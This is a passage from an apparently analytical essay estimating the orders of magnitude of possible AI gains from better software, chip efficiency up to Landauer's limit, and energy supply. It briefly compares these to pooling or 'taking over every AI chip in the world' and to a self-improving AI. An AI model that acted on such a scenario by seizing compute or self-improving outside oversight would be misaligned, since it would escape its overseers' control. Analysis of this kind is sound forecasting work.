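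The software figure includes 5 orders of magnitude from matching the efficiency of human learning, assuming a future GPT-6 takes 10^29 FLOP to train and each of its operations is as useful as one in a brain. Improving on human learning adds another 4 to 12, for a total of 9 to 17 and a midpoint of 13. If a training run of 10^26 FLOP were already enough to match a human expert, the midpoint would fall to 10.

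Davidson and Houlden later published a detailed version of this second part. They list ways to improve on human learning and guess how much each could multiply efficiency.

| Improvement | Possible gain |
|---|---|
| Far more data for a brain of its size | 10 to 100,000 times |
| A larger share of relevant data | 3 to 10 times |
| Better explanations and examples | 3 to 300 times |
| No biological limits on wiring and signals | 3 to 100 times |
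| Combining the best of human variation | 3 to 10 times |
| A better learning algorithm | 3 to 30 times |
| Direct exchange of thoughts between copies | 3 to 10 times |

The low figures multiply to about 7,000 and the high ones to about 10^14. Davidson and Houlden cut the upper end to 10^10 because some of the gains may overlap. The largest gain comes from applying the Chinchilla rule to the brain, which has about 10^14 connections but, by their count, receives only about 10^9 pieces of data in 30 years. They acknowledge that the rule may not apply to brains.

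The overall estimate means that, with a given amount of compute, the improved software could produce a system as capable as the original software would with 10^13 times as much. It does not mean that a developer could reach a given capability with 10^13 times less compute, for example by training GPT-6 with 10^16 FLOP, which a single H100 can perform in ten seconds.

For chips, the ceiling comes from Landauer's limit, a law of physics that links information to heat. Erasing one bit must release at least

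E = kT ln 2

where k is now Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature. At about 300 kelvin, or room temperature, this is 2.9 × 10^−21 joules, so one joule is enough to erase about 3.5 × 10^20 bits. Davidson and colleagues use 3 × 10^20. An 8-bit operation takes in two numbers and puts out one, so it loses at least 8 bits, and they allow 10 to cover intermediate steps. The limit is then 3 × 10^19 operations per joule, compared with about 10^13 for the best chips in their estimate, a gap of 6.5 orders of magnitude.

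Only about 2 of these are within reach of current chip technology. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, could in principle exceed the limit.

The production figure is an estimate of available energy. By the same estimate, AI chips used 0.1 to 0.3% of the world's electricity in early 2025. Raising that share a hundredfold and capturing 3,000 times as much energy with solar power on Earth would allow about 300,000 times as many chips of the same efficiency. Some of that growth has already happened, because W would use roughly 1% of the world's electricity if it ran at full power all year. Collecting all of the sun's output in space would add another 9 orders of magnitude.

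| Source of improvement | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|
| Pooling with a multiplier of 3 | 0.5 |
| Pooling the whole of W | 0.8 |
| More chips, with energy captured on Earth | about 5 |
| Better chip technology | about 6 |
| Better software | about 13 |

Davidson and Houlden estimate that effective compute, which combines hardware and software, has recently grown about tenfold a year. At that rate, taking over every AI chip in the world equals about ten months of progress, and a multiplier of 3 equals less than six. The 13 orders of magnitude in software would take 13 years at the same pace. A self-improving AI might achieve them much faster, but it would first have to discover the improvements, while the pooled chips already exist.
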